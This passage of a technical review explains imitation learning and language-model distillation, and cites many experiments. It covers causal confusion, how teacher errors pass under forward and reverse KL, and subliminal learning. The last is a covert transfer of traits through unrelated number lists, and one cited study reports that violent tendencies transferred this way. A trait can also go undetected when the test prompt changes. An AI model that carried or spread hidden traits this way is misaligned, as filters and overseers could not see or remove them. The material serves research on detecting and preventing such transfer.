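De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one student the ordinary input and another the same input plus the teacher's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Both students predicted the teacher's actions almost perfectly on recordings they hadn't trained on. When they had to act, the student with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it played worse even though it predicted the teacher's actions more accurately.

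Wang and colleagues found a similar result in a 2019 driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A student that also saw the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't. But when the students drove in the game, the one that saw past positions averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other, and needed 2.94 interventions, compared with 1.30, although both figures varied widely. Testing how well a student predicts the teacher's recordings is therefore a poor way to detect this fault, because the misleading clue is just as reliable in recordings held out from training.

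The recordings cannot show whether the light causes the braking or the braking causes the light, so de Haan and colleagues' remedy relies on experiments:

1. Describe each situation by *n* separate features, any of which might or might not be a cause of the teacher's action.
2. Train one network while hiding random sets of features from it and telling it which ones are hidden. This gives a different driver for each of the 2^*n* possible sets.
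3. Let some of these drivers act and record their total reward, or ask the teacher about the situations where they disagree most.
4. Estimate from the results how much each feature helps or hurts, and keep the set that looks best.

The fourth step makes the search practical, since 30 features give over a billion possible sets. On the two control tasks, the method found the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of trial runs.

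The games were harder because a screen image isn't already divided into features. De Haan and colleagues used another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which by itself lowered performance somewhat. Trial runs then brought the confused student up to the level of the unconfused one in two of the three games, but asking the teacher did not work in any.

### When the past reveals what is hidden

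Past observations can mislead a student, but they may also be its only way to work out what the teacher knows. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) explains why cloned students often use these observations badly.

In the paper's example, one of five levers is correct for the whole episode. The teacher knows which one and nearly always pulls it. The student doesn't know, but after each pull it gets a noisy signal of whether the lever was correct, so it could find the correct lever by trying them all.

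Suppose the teacher pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the signal is wrong 20% of the time. The student pulls a lever at random and the signal says "wrong". The chance that this lever is correct should fall from 20% to about 6%. But a cloned student has seen only histories in which the teacher did the pulling, so it treats its own pull as if the teacher had made it. The probability it assigns to the lever is then

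$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+4\times0.025\times0.8}\approx 69\%$$

where 0.025 is the chance that the teacher pulls a given wrong lever. The student pulls the same lever again, which it counts as more evidence. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In a case like this one, the student was still right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 pulls, no better than chance. Small changes to the two error rates could decide whether a cloned student latched or succeeded.

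Training on the student's own histories, as DAgger does, fixes this. The student then learns from the teacher's labels that its earlier pulls don't predict the correct lever, while the signals do. In a simulated running task, the teacher knew the target speed and the student was told only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Adding the last five steps to the input made a cloned student worse, but caused no sharp decline in a DAgger student.

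This works only if the student's past observations reveal the hidden information. Swamy and colleagues cite proofs that a student can't in general imitate a teacher who relies on something that leaves no trace in what the student observes. Hidden information that changes at every step is also a problem, because old observations soon stop being useful. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that copying an all-seeing teacher works if the previous situation, the last action and the new observation together determine the current situation.

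Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, tested the effect of randomness on simulated walking robots. When the robots moved predictably, DAgger with an all-seeing teacher gave better results and took less computing time than reinforcement learning without one. As the researchers added random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger. In these noisy conditions, seeing more past frames did not help DAgger, though it sometimes helped reinforcement learning.

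### What the remedies cost

Builders can restrict the teacher, as Nguyen and colleagues did, only if they can rewrite it. A builder with recordings of human drivers can't go back and make the drivers ignore what the camera missed. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned their changes to driving and tested them only on a rule-based teacher in simulation.

Song and colleagues trained teachers in simulation with different amounts of motor noise, then had students copy them in an environment with a fixed amount. Some teachers trained with more noise than that environment had produced better students than the teacher trained with the same amount. The improvement was large for a humanoid robot and small for a robot dog. Training with noise probably makes a teacher act similarly in similar situations, so it matters less if the student can't tell those situations apart. The benefit disappeared when the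 student's environment had no noise.

If the teacher is fixed, the student can copy it only where copying is possible. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, trains a second student purely by imitation and measures its distance *d* from the teacher in each situation. The main student's loss is then

$$w\cdot L_{\text{imitation}}+(1-w)\cdot L_{\text{reward}},\qquad w=e^{-\alpha d}$$

where *α* sets how quickly trust in the teacher falls. In the middle of the lighthouse corridor, *d* is ln 2, so with *α* = 10 the weight on imitation is about 0.001 and the student learns almost entirely from reward. Once it can see the goal, *d* is zero and it copies the teacher.

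On the locked-door task, ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1, while pure imitation averaged −0.59 and pure reinforcement learning averaged 0. In a realistic navigation simulator, ADVISOR reached the goal 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning did slightly better when the task was to find a type of object, scoring 31.6% to ADVISOR's 29.9%.

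ADVISOR needs a reward and a safe place to explore. It also weights the teacher's instructions only by how predictable they are. When Weihs and colleagues made a teacher give random instructions near the goal, ADVISOR gave them little weight and still did well. But if a teacher always drives into closed ramps and the student can recognise those ramps, the teacher is perfectly predictable, so ADVISOR would copy it with full weight.

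The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes a similar method for language models, which ignores the teacher wherever its word probabilities differ too much from the student's. Hossain and colleagues instead train only on attempts in which the student reached the right answer. When a small model continued from partway through a failed attempt, it reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution in its prompt and 37% without it. For successful attempts, the figures were 99% and 95%, so on those attempts the teacher was using little information that the student lacked.

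With this restriction, models of three sizes improved by 3.2 to 3.8 points on competition mathematics. The usual method's gain shrank from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest. The restricted method requires eight attempts at each problem, and problems the student never solves normally contribute nothing, even though those are where it most needs help.

Causal methods can sometimes work from recordings alone, but only under strong assumptions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use airline pricing as an example. The experts who set profit margins know about seasonal demand, which the records omit. Fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin, also push the recorded prices up and down. If the costs at one time are related to the recent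 history, a cloned student learns

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t\mid h_t]=\mathbb{E}[\text{expert's intended action}\mid h_t]+\mathbb{E}[\text{noise}_t\mid h_t]$$

where *a_t* is the recorded price and *h_t* the history so far. The last term is an error that the experts never intended, and more records don't remove it.

Shao and colleagues assume that the noise is added to the action and that noise from *k* or more steps ago is unrelated to the current noise, so the history up to *k* steps ago contains no information about the current noise. Their method trains one network to generate plausible recent histories from that older history, and a second to predict prices from the generated histories. In a simulation of the pricing problem, the method came closest to the experts, while ordinary cloning, with or without history, did little better than random pricing.

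The builder has to supply *k*, or an upper limit on it, and generally can't verify it from data. A larger *k* also leaves the method with older, less useful clues. With *k* at 20 steps, the method did about as well as one that didn't infer seasonal demand at all. Even when every assumption holds, the student learns only the experts' average action given the history, so any part of demand that can't be inferred from the history still causes error.

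## Distillation: learning from a model's outputs token by token

Most of the students described so far learned from one recorded action per situation. In distillation, a student can also learn from the probabilities behind the teacher's choice. Suppose a teacher network at a closed ramp gives "go" 80% and "stop" 20%. The hard label is just "go", while the soft label is the pair of probabilities, which gives the student both the teacher's mistake and the 20% it assigned to the correct action.

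If the teacher's hard labels varied at those odds, a student would need many similar scenes to learn that the teacher outputs "stop" one time in five. A soft label gives the student that probability in one scene, though the probability is no more accurate.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others. They argue that the probabilities a network assigns to wrong answers contain much of what it has learned. For example, a network is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

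Such probabilities are often too small to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature. Suppose a teacher is almost certain that a handwritten digit is a 2, and gives a probability of one in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7. At a temperature of 20, counting only these three digits, the probabilities of 2, 3 and 7 become 54%, 27% and 19%. The student trains at the same temperature and uses a temperature of 1 afterwards.

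Write *z_i* for the student's score for option *i*, *p_i* for the probability that results from it and *q_i* for the teacher's probability. The loss *C* then changes with each score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(p_i - q_i)$$

Training therefore raises the score of any option that the teacher considers likelier than the student does.

In a test on handwritten digits, a small network trained only on correct labels made 146 errors. One also trained to match a large network's soft labels made 74, close to the large network's 67. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student still learned about 3s from the soft labels on other digits, and it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely.

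Soft labels can teach a student about inputs missing from its own training data, but the student could also learn the teacher's mistakes about those inputs. Language models can even pass traits to a student through text unrelated to those traits.

Distillation also produces an inexact copy of the teacher. When Stanton and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a student of identical design, the two agreed on only about 77% of test images. Even on training images, they agreed on only 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the student's weights started three-eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's, but a quarter of the way wasn't enough. The student had the capacity to copy its teacher, but ordinary training didn't find the right weights.

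### From the teacher's text to the student's

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prefix, the text so far.

The simplest way to distil a language model is to have the teacher write answers and train the student on them. Cui and Pei (2026) point out in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that builders usually take only one answer per prompt, which discards the rest of the teacher's distribution. Each student's answers then vary less than its teacher's, while students from separate training runs still differ from one another. Averaging *k* answers reduces the noise from sampling in proportion to 1/*k*, but it does not reduce the teacher's consistent errors.

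A student that trains on the teacher's text can also drift, because it later continues from prefixes it wrote itself. On-policy distillation addresses this much as DAgger does. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) describes a general version of the method. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba used distillation to train small Qwen3 models from a large one, and that DeepSeek-V4's developers used it to combine several specialist models into one.

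In the most common form, each token *y* that the student writes receives the grade

$$A(y) = \log q(y) - \log p(y)$$

where *q* is the teacher's probability and *p* the student's. If the teacher gives a token 40% and the student gives it 20%, the grade is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token likelier. A negative grade makes it less likely. The grade measures only how the two models' preferences differ, so a false statement gets a positive grade if the teacher is more inclined to make it.

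### Forward and reverse KL

The mismatch between teacher and student can be measured in two directions:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Forward KL weights each token by how often the teacher would choose it, so it mainly penalises a student for leaving out things the teacher does. Reverse KL uses the student's frequencies instead, so it mainly penalises a student for doing things the teacher wouldn't. The average of the grades above is the negative of the reverse KL, so training the student to raise its grades reduces reverse KL.

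Suppose a teacher ends a list too early 20% of the time and the student does so 0.07% of the time. The forward KL is 0.95 and the reverse KL is 0.22. If the student never ended the list early, the forward KL would be infinite, while the reverse KL would barely change.

Forward and reverse KL lead to different compromises when the student can't match its teacher. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a student that can represent only one cluster of steering angles will, under forward KL, spread its probability across both sides, including the angles in between that steer into the obstacle. Under reverse KL, it will concentrate its probability on one side.

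### The list that ended one item early

*ErrOPD* tests whether the direction of the KL divergence affects which errors a student inherits. Each model received eight products or reviews and had to return a list of all eight IDs with scores. After fine-tuning on lists that left out the last item a fifth of the time, the teachers ended 19–22% of their own lists one item early, but the students did so in at most one of 808 samples.

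The students wrote their own lists in both conditions. They trained on the grades for reverse KL, and learned to predict a token sampled from the teacher at each point in their text for forward KL. Training lasted 42 steps of 128 prompts each.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Rise in student's error rate, forward KL | Rise, reverse KL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | 13.4 points | under 0.05 |
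| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 |

The result was similar when the teacher repeated an ID instead. Even when a teacher ended 78% of its lists early, the reverse-KL students didn't copy this error within 42 steps, while forward KL raised the error rate by 63 points. Reverse KL did teach the students other things, and it moved the Qwen3 student's scores in the list toward its teacher's faster than forward KL did.

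Students trained with forward KL sometimes learned to make an error where the teacher did, but not the same error. In the false-ID experiment described earlier, no student reproduced the teacher's ID, but the forward-KL students wrote some other nonexistent ID in 12.3% of samples. Another teacher added an explanatory sentence after 14.4% of its database queries. Its forward-KL students kept writing after 25.2% of theirs, but never wrote that sentence. The inheritance rate for these students is zero because their wrong answers differ from their teachers'.

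### Why reverse KL barely moves a rare error

The difference follows from how each objective changes a single decision. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the student and the teacher end the list early. Write logit *p* for the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A small change in the log-odds changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so the derivatives are

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}{d\,\mathrm{logit}\,p} = p-q \qquad\qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}{d\,\mathrm{logit}\,p} = p(1-p)\,(\mathrm{logit}\,p-\mathrm{logit}\,q)$$

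Training moves in the opposite direction to the derivative. It raises the score for ending the list and lowers the score for continuing by the same amount, which doubles the effect on the log-odds. With a learning rate *η*, the changes are

$$\text{forward: } 2\eta\,(q-p) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } 2\eta\,p(1-p)\,(\mathrm{logit}\,q-\mathrm{logit}\,p)$$

Both stop when the student reaches the teacher's rate. But the reverse-KL change contains the student's own probability as a factor, so it almost vanishes for something the student rarely does. With a teacher that errs 20% of the time and *η* set to 1, the changes are:

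| Student's starting error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.07% | 0.399 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.380 | 0.064 |
| 3% | 0.340 | 0.122 |
| 10% | 0.200 | 0.146 |

At 0.07%, the student ends a list early about once in 1,400 tries. The token that ends the list gets a large positive grade. Otherwise the student continues and gets a slightly negative grade, which hardly changes its scores because it already gives continuing a probability of almost 100%.

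Rare sampling is only part of the explanation. Reverse KL also passed on almost none of the error in 42 steps when it compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible token, whether or not the student wrote it, because the small factor remains.

They then tested the factor directly by changing the size of the training gradient, the push that each token gives to the student's weights. The decision after the seventh item made up 0.6% of the positions in the Qwen3 student's text and supplied about 0.1% of the total push under reverse KL and 5–14% under forward KL. When they enlarged the reverse-KL push at this decision alone to match forward KL's, without changing its direction, the Qwen3 students made the error in 20% of samples and the Llama students in 24%. Tripling the push was enough to produce the error in 7% of the Qwen3 students' samples.

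The opposite change was less conclusive. Shrinking forward KL's push at the decision until it matched reverse KL's eliminated the error in Llama but only halved it in Qwen3, to 8.8%. All the decisions share the same weights, so training on other tokens also affected this decision.

The formula correctly predicts which objective passes on the error and where training ends up, but not how fast training gets there. For the Qwen3 student, it predicts a rise of 1.7 points in 42 steps of reverse KL, but the actual rise was close to zero. It also predicts that no run would acquire the error within 210 steps.

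### How the error gets through anyway

When the researchers extended reverse-KL training to 210 steps, 3 of 8 Qwen3 runs acquired the error. Those three students ended 17–20% of their lists early, about as often as the teacher, while the other five almost never did. On the same task, 2 of 8 Olmo runs and 1 of 24 Llama runs acquired it. A short test that finds no inherited error may therefore have ended too soon.

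A student that already makes the mistake occasionally learns it much faster. Qwen3 students that began with an error rate of 0.11% saw that rate rise by an average of 11.7 points in 42 steps, while those that began at 0.05% saw a rise of only 1.0. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold for this faster learning lay between 0.09% and 0.33%. Builders would need thousands of samples to detect such rates before training.

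A student can also pick up its teacher's error while the teacher is correcting a related habit. One Qwen3 student was built so that it often continued past the end of the list but never stopped early. Its teacher, which had the early-stopping error, corrected the overruns, but in learning to stop, the student also learned to stop one item too soon in 9% of samples. A teacher without the error corrected the overruns just as well and didn't cause early stopping.

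Some methods try to help the student surpass its teacher by exaggerating the differences in the grades, but this also exaggerates inherited errors. In a student that initially made the error on 1.3% of samples, the error rate rose by 19.8 percentage points with ordinary reverse KL and by 48.1 with the exaggerated version, which left the student far worse than its teacher.

It isn't clear how well these results apply to ordinary behaviour. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times as much training, students readily adopted teacher phrases that were absent from 1,024 of their own samples. Most of these phrases were new combinations of words the students already used, so the individual tokens may not have been rare for them.

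Reverse KL also does not correct a blind spot that the student already shares with its teacher. If both models give "go" a probability of 80% at a closed ramp, every grade there is zero and the student does not change. Since the formula does not distinguish mistakes from skills, a good habit that the student lacks might spread as slowly as an error, but ErrOPD tested only errors.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of such a limit. It tested a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems before and after distillation. The distilled versions did better with up to about 64 attempts per problem, but the original nearly caught up with as many as 1,024. Distillation had mostly increased the frequency of correct answers that the student could already produce.

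Yu and colleagues try to keep a weak teacher's limitations out by using the difference between two models. Their teacher's scores are

$$z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)$$

where *z*_base comes from the student's starting model, *z*⁺ from a smaller model after reinforcement learning and *z*⁻ from the same smaller model before it. The constant *α* sets the strength of the adjustment. On competition mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 46.5% after ordinary on-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter specialist, which itself scored 48.8%. With the combined scores, the student reached 51.8%.

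If the smaller model was equally biased toward an error before and after reinforcement learning, the subtraction cancels that bias. Errors that reinforcement learning introduced remain, as do errors in the student's starting model.

### Grading text that is already wrong

In on-policy distillation, the teacher has to judge each token given what the student has already written, including its mistakes. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how well a teacher does this by cutting a student's mathematics answers at several points and having the teacher finish each partial answer 16 times.

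On problems that the teacher usually solved on its own, it reached the right answer 82% of the time when it started from scratch. When it continued from near the end of a student's wrong attempt, it did so only 29% of the time, and 35% of its continuations ended in the student's wrong answer. When the student's attempt was correct, the teacher was right at least 93% of the time, so the length of the text didn't cause the drop. The teacher picks up the student's error, and its grades can then reinforce that error in the student.

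Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested what happens when most of the student's text may be wrong. They used Qwen3-4B to train Qwen3-1.7B on 904 problems that the student had failed at least a quarter of the time. In all eight configurations, the student came closer to its teacher during training but scored lower on held-out problems. If gains and losses were equally likely, eight losses would occur 1 time in 256, and eight results in the same direction 1 time in 128.

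That calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One configuration had no teacher and another imitated reference solutions, so only six directly tested distillation. The configurations also weren't independent, since they largely shared the same student and test problems. The main test had only 30 problems, and its scores varied widely. Three training runs of one configuration changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, while the student before this training scored from 40.0% to 46.7% on repeated tests. The experiment is good evidence that this training did not help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

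The same software raised a weaker student's score from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 easier problems that hadn't been selected for failure, which makes a bug unlikely. But the student, the teacher and the difficulty all changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong text.

A teacher's grades can favour wrong answers for other reasons. Wang and colleagues compared the average grades of a student's correct and incorrect attempts. Their most accurate teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model, consistently graded the incorrect attempts higher. Its student stayed near 2% on a competition test, while a less accurate 1.7-billion-parameter teacher produced the best student.

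The grading itself also created two errors. Some students wrote longer and longer answers until they hit the length limit. If training uses the average grade per token, adding 900 filler tokens graded 0 to an attempt with 100 tokens graded −0.5 raises the average to −0.05. Other students stopped after a safe opening that the teacher graded highly. Limiting extreme grades prevented both errors.

A teacher that continues a mistake may still be able to recognise it. In the experiment with the cut-off answers, between 73% and 81% of the errors that the teacher pointed out were real, and this share hardly depended on whether it could finish the answer correctly. The researchers used this in a method called CriticOPD:

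1. The student attempts a problem.
2. If the answer is wrong, the teacher lists the errors, with the reference answer to help it.
3. The student keeps its text up to the last error and writes a new ending with the criticism in view.
4. The teacher grades the new ending with the criticism in view, and the student trains on those grades without seeing the criticism.

This raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average on six mathematics tests to 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation. Leaving out the reference answer lowered the score by 0.85 points, while leaving out the criticism lowered it by 5.9. The builder still needs ground truth to know which attempts are wrong.

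The teacher can also write the correction, as in some of the coding-agent experiments described earlier. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) compares four ways of training agents and reports that agents trained on the teacher's corrections recovered best from earlier mistakes.

### Learning from problems the teacher fails

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, found that training on problems the teacher fails is not much less useful than training on problems it solves, which suggests that a teacher's grades don't depend on its ability to solve the problem. For each student, they took two teachers and collected 7,000 problems that both teachers solved and 7,000 that both failed. They distilled each student from each teacher on each set and measured the change in the student's average score on six mathematics competitions.

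| Student | Teacher | Change after problems both teachers solved | Change after problems both failed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The choice of teacher mattered far more than whether it could solve the problems. The two useful teachers had received extra reinforcement learning. (A problem counted as solved or failed on the basis of one attempt, so the teachers could probably have solved some of the failed ones on another try.)

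Yang, Tang and colleagues suggest that students learn where to keep several lines of reasoning open. To test this, they built an artificial teacher from the student's own token probabilities, which by themselves would teach it nothing. The student was R1-Distill-1.5B, and they adjusted the temperature at every token until the entropy matched JustRL's. This changed how certain the teacher was at each token but not which tokens it preferred. Distilling from it raised the student's average by 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 for distilling from JustRL itself. A student can therefore gain from its teacher's pattern of uncertainty even when the teacher's preferred tokens are no better than its own.

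The two October papers' measurements are compatible, because one selected problems that the student often failed and the other selected problems that the teachers failed. Their explanations are harder to reconcile. Problems that both teachers failed are probably hard for the student too, so much of the student text that the teachers graded was probably wrong. Qwen3-1.7B still gained 13.7 points, so wrong student text can't be enough to make distillation fail.

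The teacher may explain more of the difference. When Yang, Tang and colleagues used an ordinary Qwen3-4B to teach Qwen3-1.7B on a standard problem set, the student gained only 0.5 points, compared with 15.3 when the teacher had extra reinforcement learning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also used a Qwen3-4B without that extra training, so their student may have had little to gain on any problems. Their student also started out much stronger because it could reason at length before answering. To separate these causes, researchers would have to keep the student and teacher fixed and sort the problems by which of the two could solve them.

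Neither paper measured the inheritance rate. A student that scores 13.7 points higher after training on problems its teacher failed may have learned better reasoning habits while also copying some of the teacher's wrong answers. Competition scores would not reveal this unless the test included problems that trigger those errors.

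## Traits carried by unrelated data

A builder who knew what to look for could have deleted the shortened lists in the ErrOPD experiment before training on them. But language models can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to it, so the builder would find no examples of the trait to delete.

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025, called it subliminal learning, and published a later version of the work in *Nature* in 2026. Their basic experiment goes as follows:

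1. Write a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every conversation, telling a language model that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue thousands of short lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Take a fresh copy of the same model, without the prompt, and train it on the remaining replies.
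5. Ask this student to name its favourite animal.

The student names the owl more often than before. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with wolves and 10,000 lists on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. In one setup, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Harmful traits can transfer too. In *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Hughes (2026) reported that models picked up violent tendencies from training data that contained no references to violence.

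The usual control is a student trained on numbers from the same model without the animal prompt. This control matters because training on such neutral data can also shift a model's preferences, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers between replies, which destroyed their order and sharply reduced the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They also had other language models examine the data, and none could identify the trait.

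### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. The argument is short for squared error. Suppose the teacher and the student start with identical weights, and the teacher then takes a small training step *εa*, where *a* is the step's direction and *ε* its size. For any input, let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *εJa*.

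The student takes one small step to reduce this difference. With a learning rate *η*, gradient descent moves its weights by

$$b = \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}Ja$$

To compare the two directions, multiply them together:

$$a\cdot b = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\|Ja\|^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If the teacher's step made the teacher better at expressing a love of owls, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot make the student worse at it.

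A teacher and a student each have two weights and output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Both start at (0, 0), and the teacher moves to (0.3, 0.1). On the input (1, −1) the teacher outputs 0.2, and one training step toward that output, with a learning rate of 0.5, moves the student to (0.1, −0.1). The student's second weight moves away from the teacher's, but overall the student is closer to the teacher. On the input (1, −3) the teacher outputs 0, as does a student at (0, 0), so that student learns nothing.

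Sharing the same starting weights makes no difference in this example, because each weight has the same effect in both models. But in a deep network, a weight's effect depends on all the others. A student with different starting weights can match the same outputs through an unrelated change to its weights, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed only slightly and that the student takes a single small step on the teacher's actual outputs. The owl experiment breaks these assumptions. The teacher's weights didn't change at all, since its trait came from a prompt, and the student took hundreds of steps on sampled and filtered text. So the theorem makes the result plausible, but it doesn't prove that the result must happen or predict how large the effect will be.

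In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) measured how far a teacher can move before the transfer stops. Their teacher was a small network that learned to classify handwritten digits, with three spare outputs that received no training. The student started from the same weights and learned to match only the spare outputs, on images of pure noise. It then recognised 54.3% of real digits, where guessing would give 10%.

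Raising the teacher's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.01 reduced the student's accuracy to 10.4%, although the teacher still classified 94.8% of digits correctly and the spare outputs contained almost as much information about the digits as before. The teacher's weights had probably moved too far from the shared starting point for the student to use that information. A shared starting point may therefore not be enough to pass on a trait if one of the models has since been trained much further.

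### How a list of numbers can contain a preference

Most of the numbers in a reply would be the same whichever animal the prompt named. Schrodi and colleagues called the exceptions divergence tokens. These are the positions where teachers with different traits would continue differently. When they excluded these positions from training, most of the transfer disappeared. They also found that the trait still transferred when they left out numbers thought to be entangled with the animal. This weakened an earlier explanation by Zur and colleagues, in which making an entangled number such as "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely.

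Divergence tokens show where in the data the signal is, but not why learning a few numbers should change a favourite animal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a model's internal activations. They computed the teacher's vector as the average difference that the animal prompt made to its activations, and then ran these tests:

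| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Generate the numbers with the vector instead of the prompt | The student acquires the trait |
| Keep the prompt but remove the vector's direction from the teacher | Nearly all of the transfer disappears |
| Add the student's learned vector to an untrained copy | The copy expresses the trait |
| Reset the trained student along its learned direction | Over half of the trait disappears |

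The theory also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector never changed the model's stated favourite, and none of the four transferred.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, looked for the same imprint and found it only when they had used a steering vector to create the teacher's trait. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference just as well, but their activations did not align with the vector. The two teams used different vectors, which weakens this as evidence against Blank and colleagues. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues measured the prompt's own effect on the teacher. However, Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, and the choice of vector cannot explain that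 failure.

A broader comparison favours the steering account. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from 30 different traits at a time and measured how much each of the 30 possible answers gained. They then added each prompt's vector to an untrained copy of the model and measured the gains again. Across twelve setups, the two sets of gains had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81. Two measures based on entangled numbers had correlations of only −0.13 to 0.44.

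The steering vector describes the change in the student, and the divergence tokens show where the evidence is in the data, so the two accounts are compatible. Neither requires a meaningful link between cats and particular numbers, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested for such links by adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. Noise should obscure meaningful associations, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This suggests that much of the signal depends on accidental connections inside a particular network.

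### The dispute over LoRA

Many of these experiments used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on whose size is called its rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak at middling ranks to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for every rank, and it was far too low for the smallest add-ons. With a separately tuned rate, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 examples, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. But with 500,000 examples, the second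 kind of student acquired the preference strongly too, so LoRA isn't necessary. (Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer in students that still wrote sensible text, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to typical training.)

The most restricted students inherited the most here, whereas in the earlier examples a student that could represent less sometimes avoided its teacher's errors. Penalties that keep the weights small also increased inheritance, as did more data, provided the examples were new. Repeating the same 10,000 examples 40 times did not make up for having fewer distinct ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a restricted student cannot memorise thousands of lists, and that the simplest change that fits them all is to behave like a model that loves cats.

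*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* describes a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities, applied most strongly early in training. The penalty substantially reduced the transfer of traits while keeping much of the improvement on the intended task. But Feng and colleagues found that a stronger, related penalty increased transfer when the training data were pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Nobody has yet compared the two penalties under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether the timing or the type of data explains the difference.

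Another of Nief and colleagues' findings is unaffected by the dispute, and it complicates testing a student for inherited traits. They trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, 13.0% under an empty prompt, and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt, so a test using the default prompt would have missed the trait.

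### How closely related the models must be

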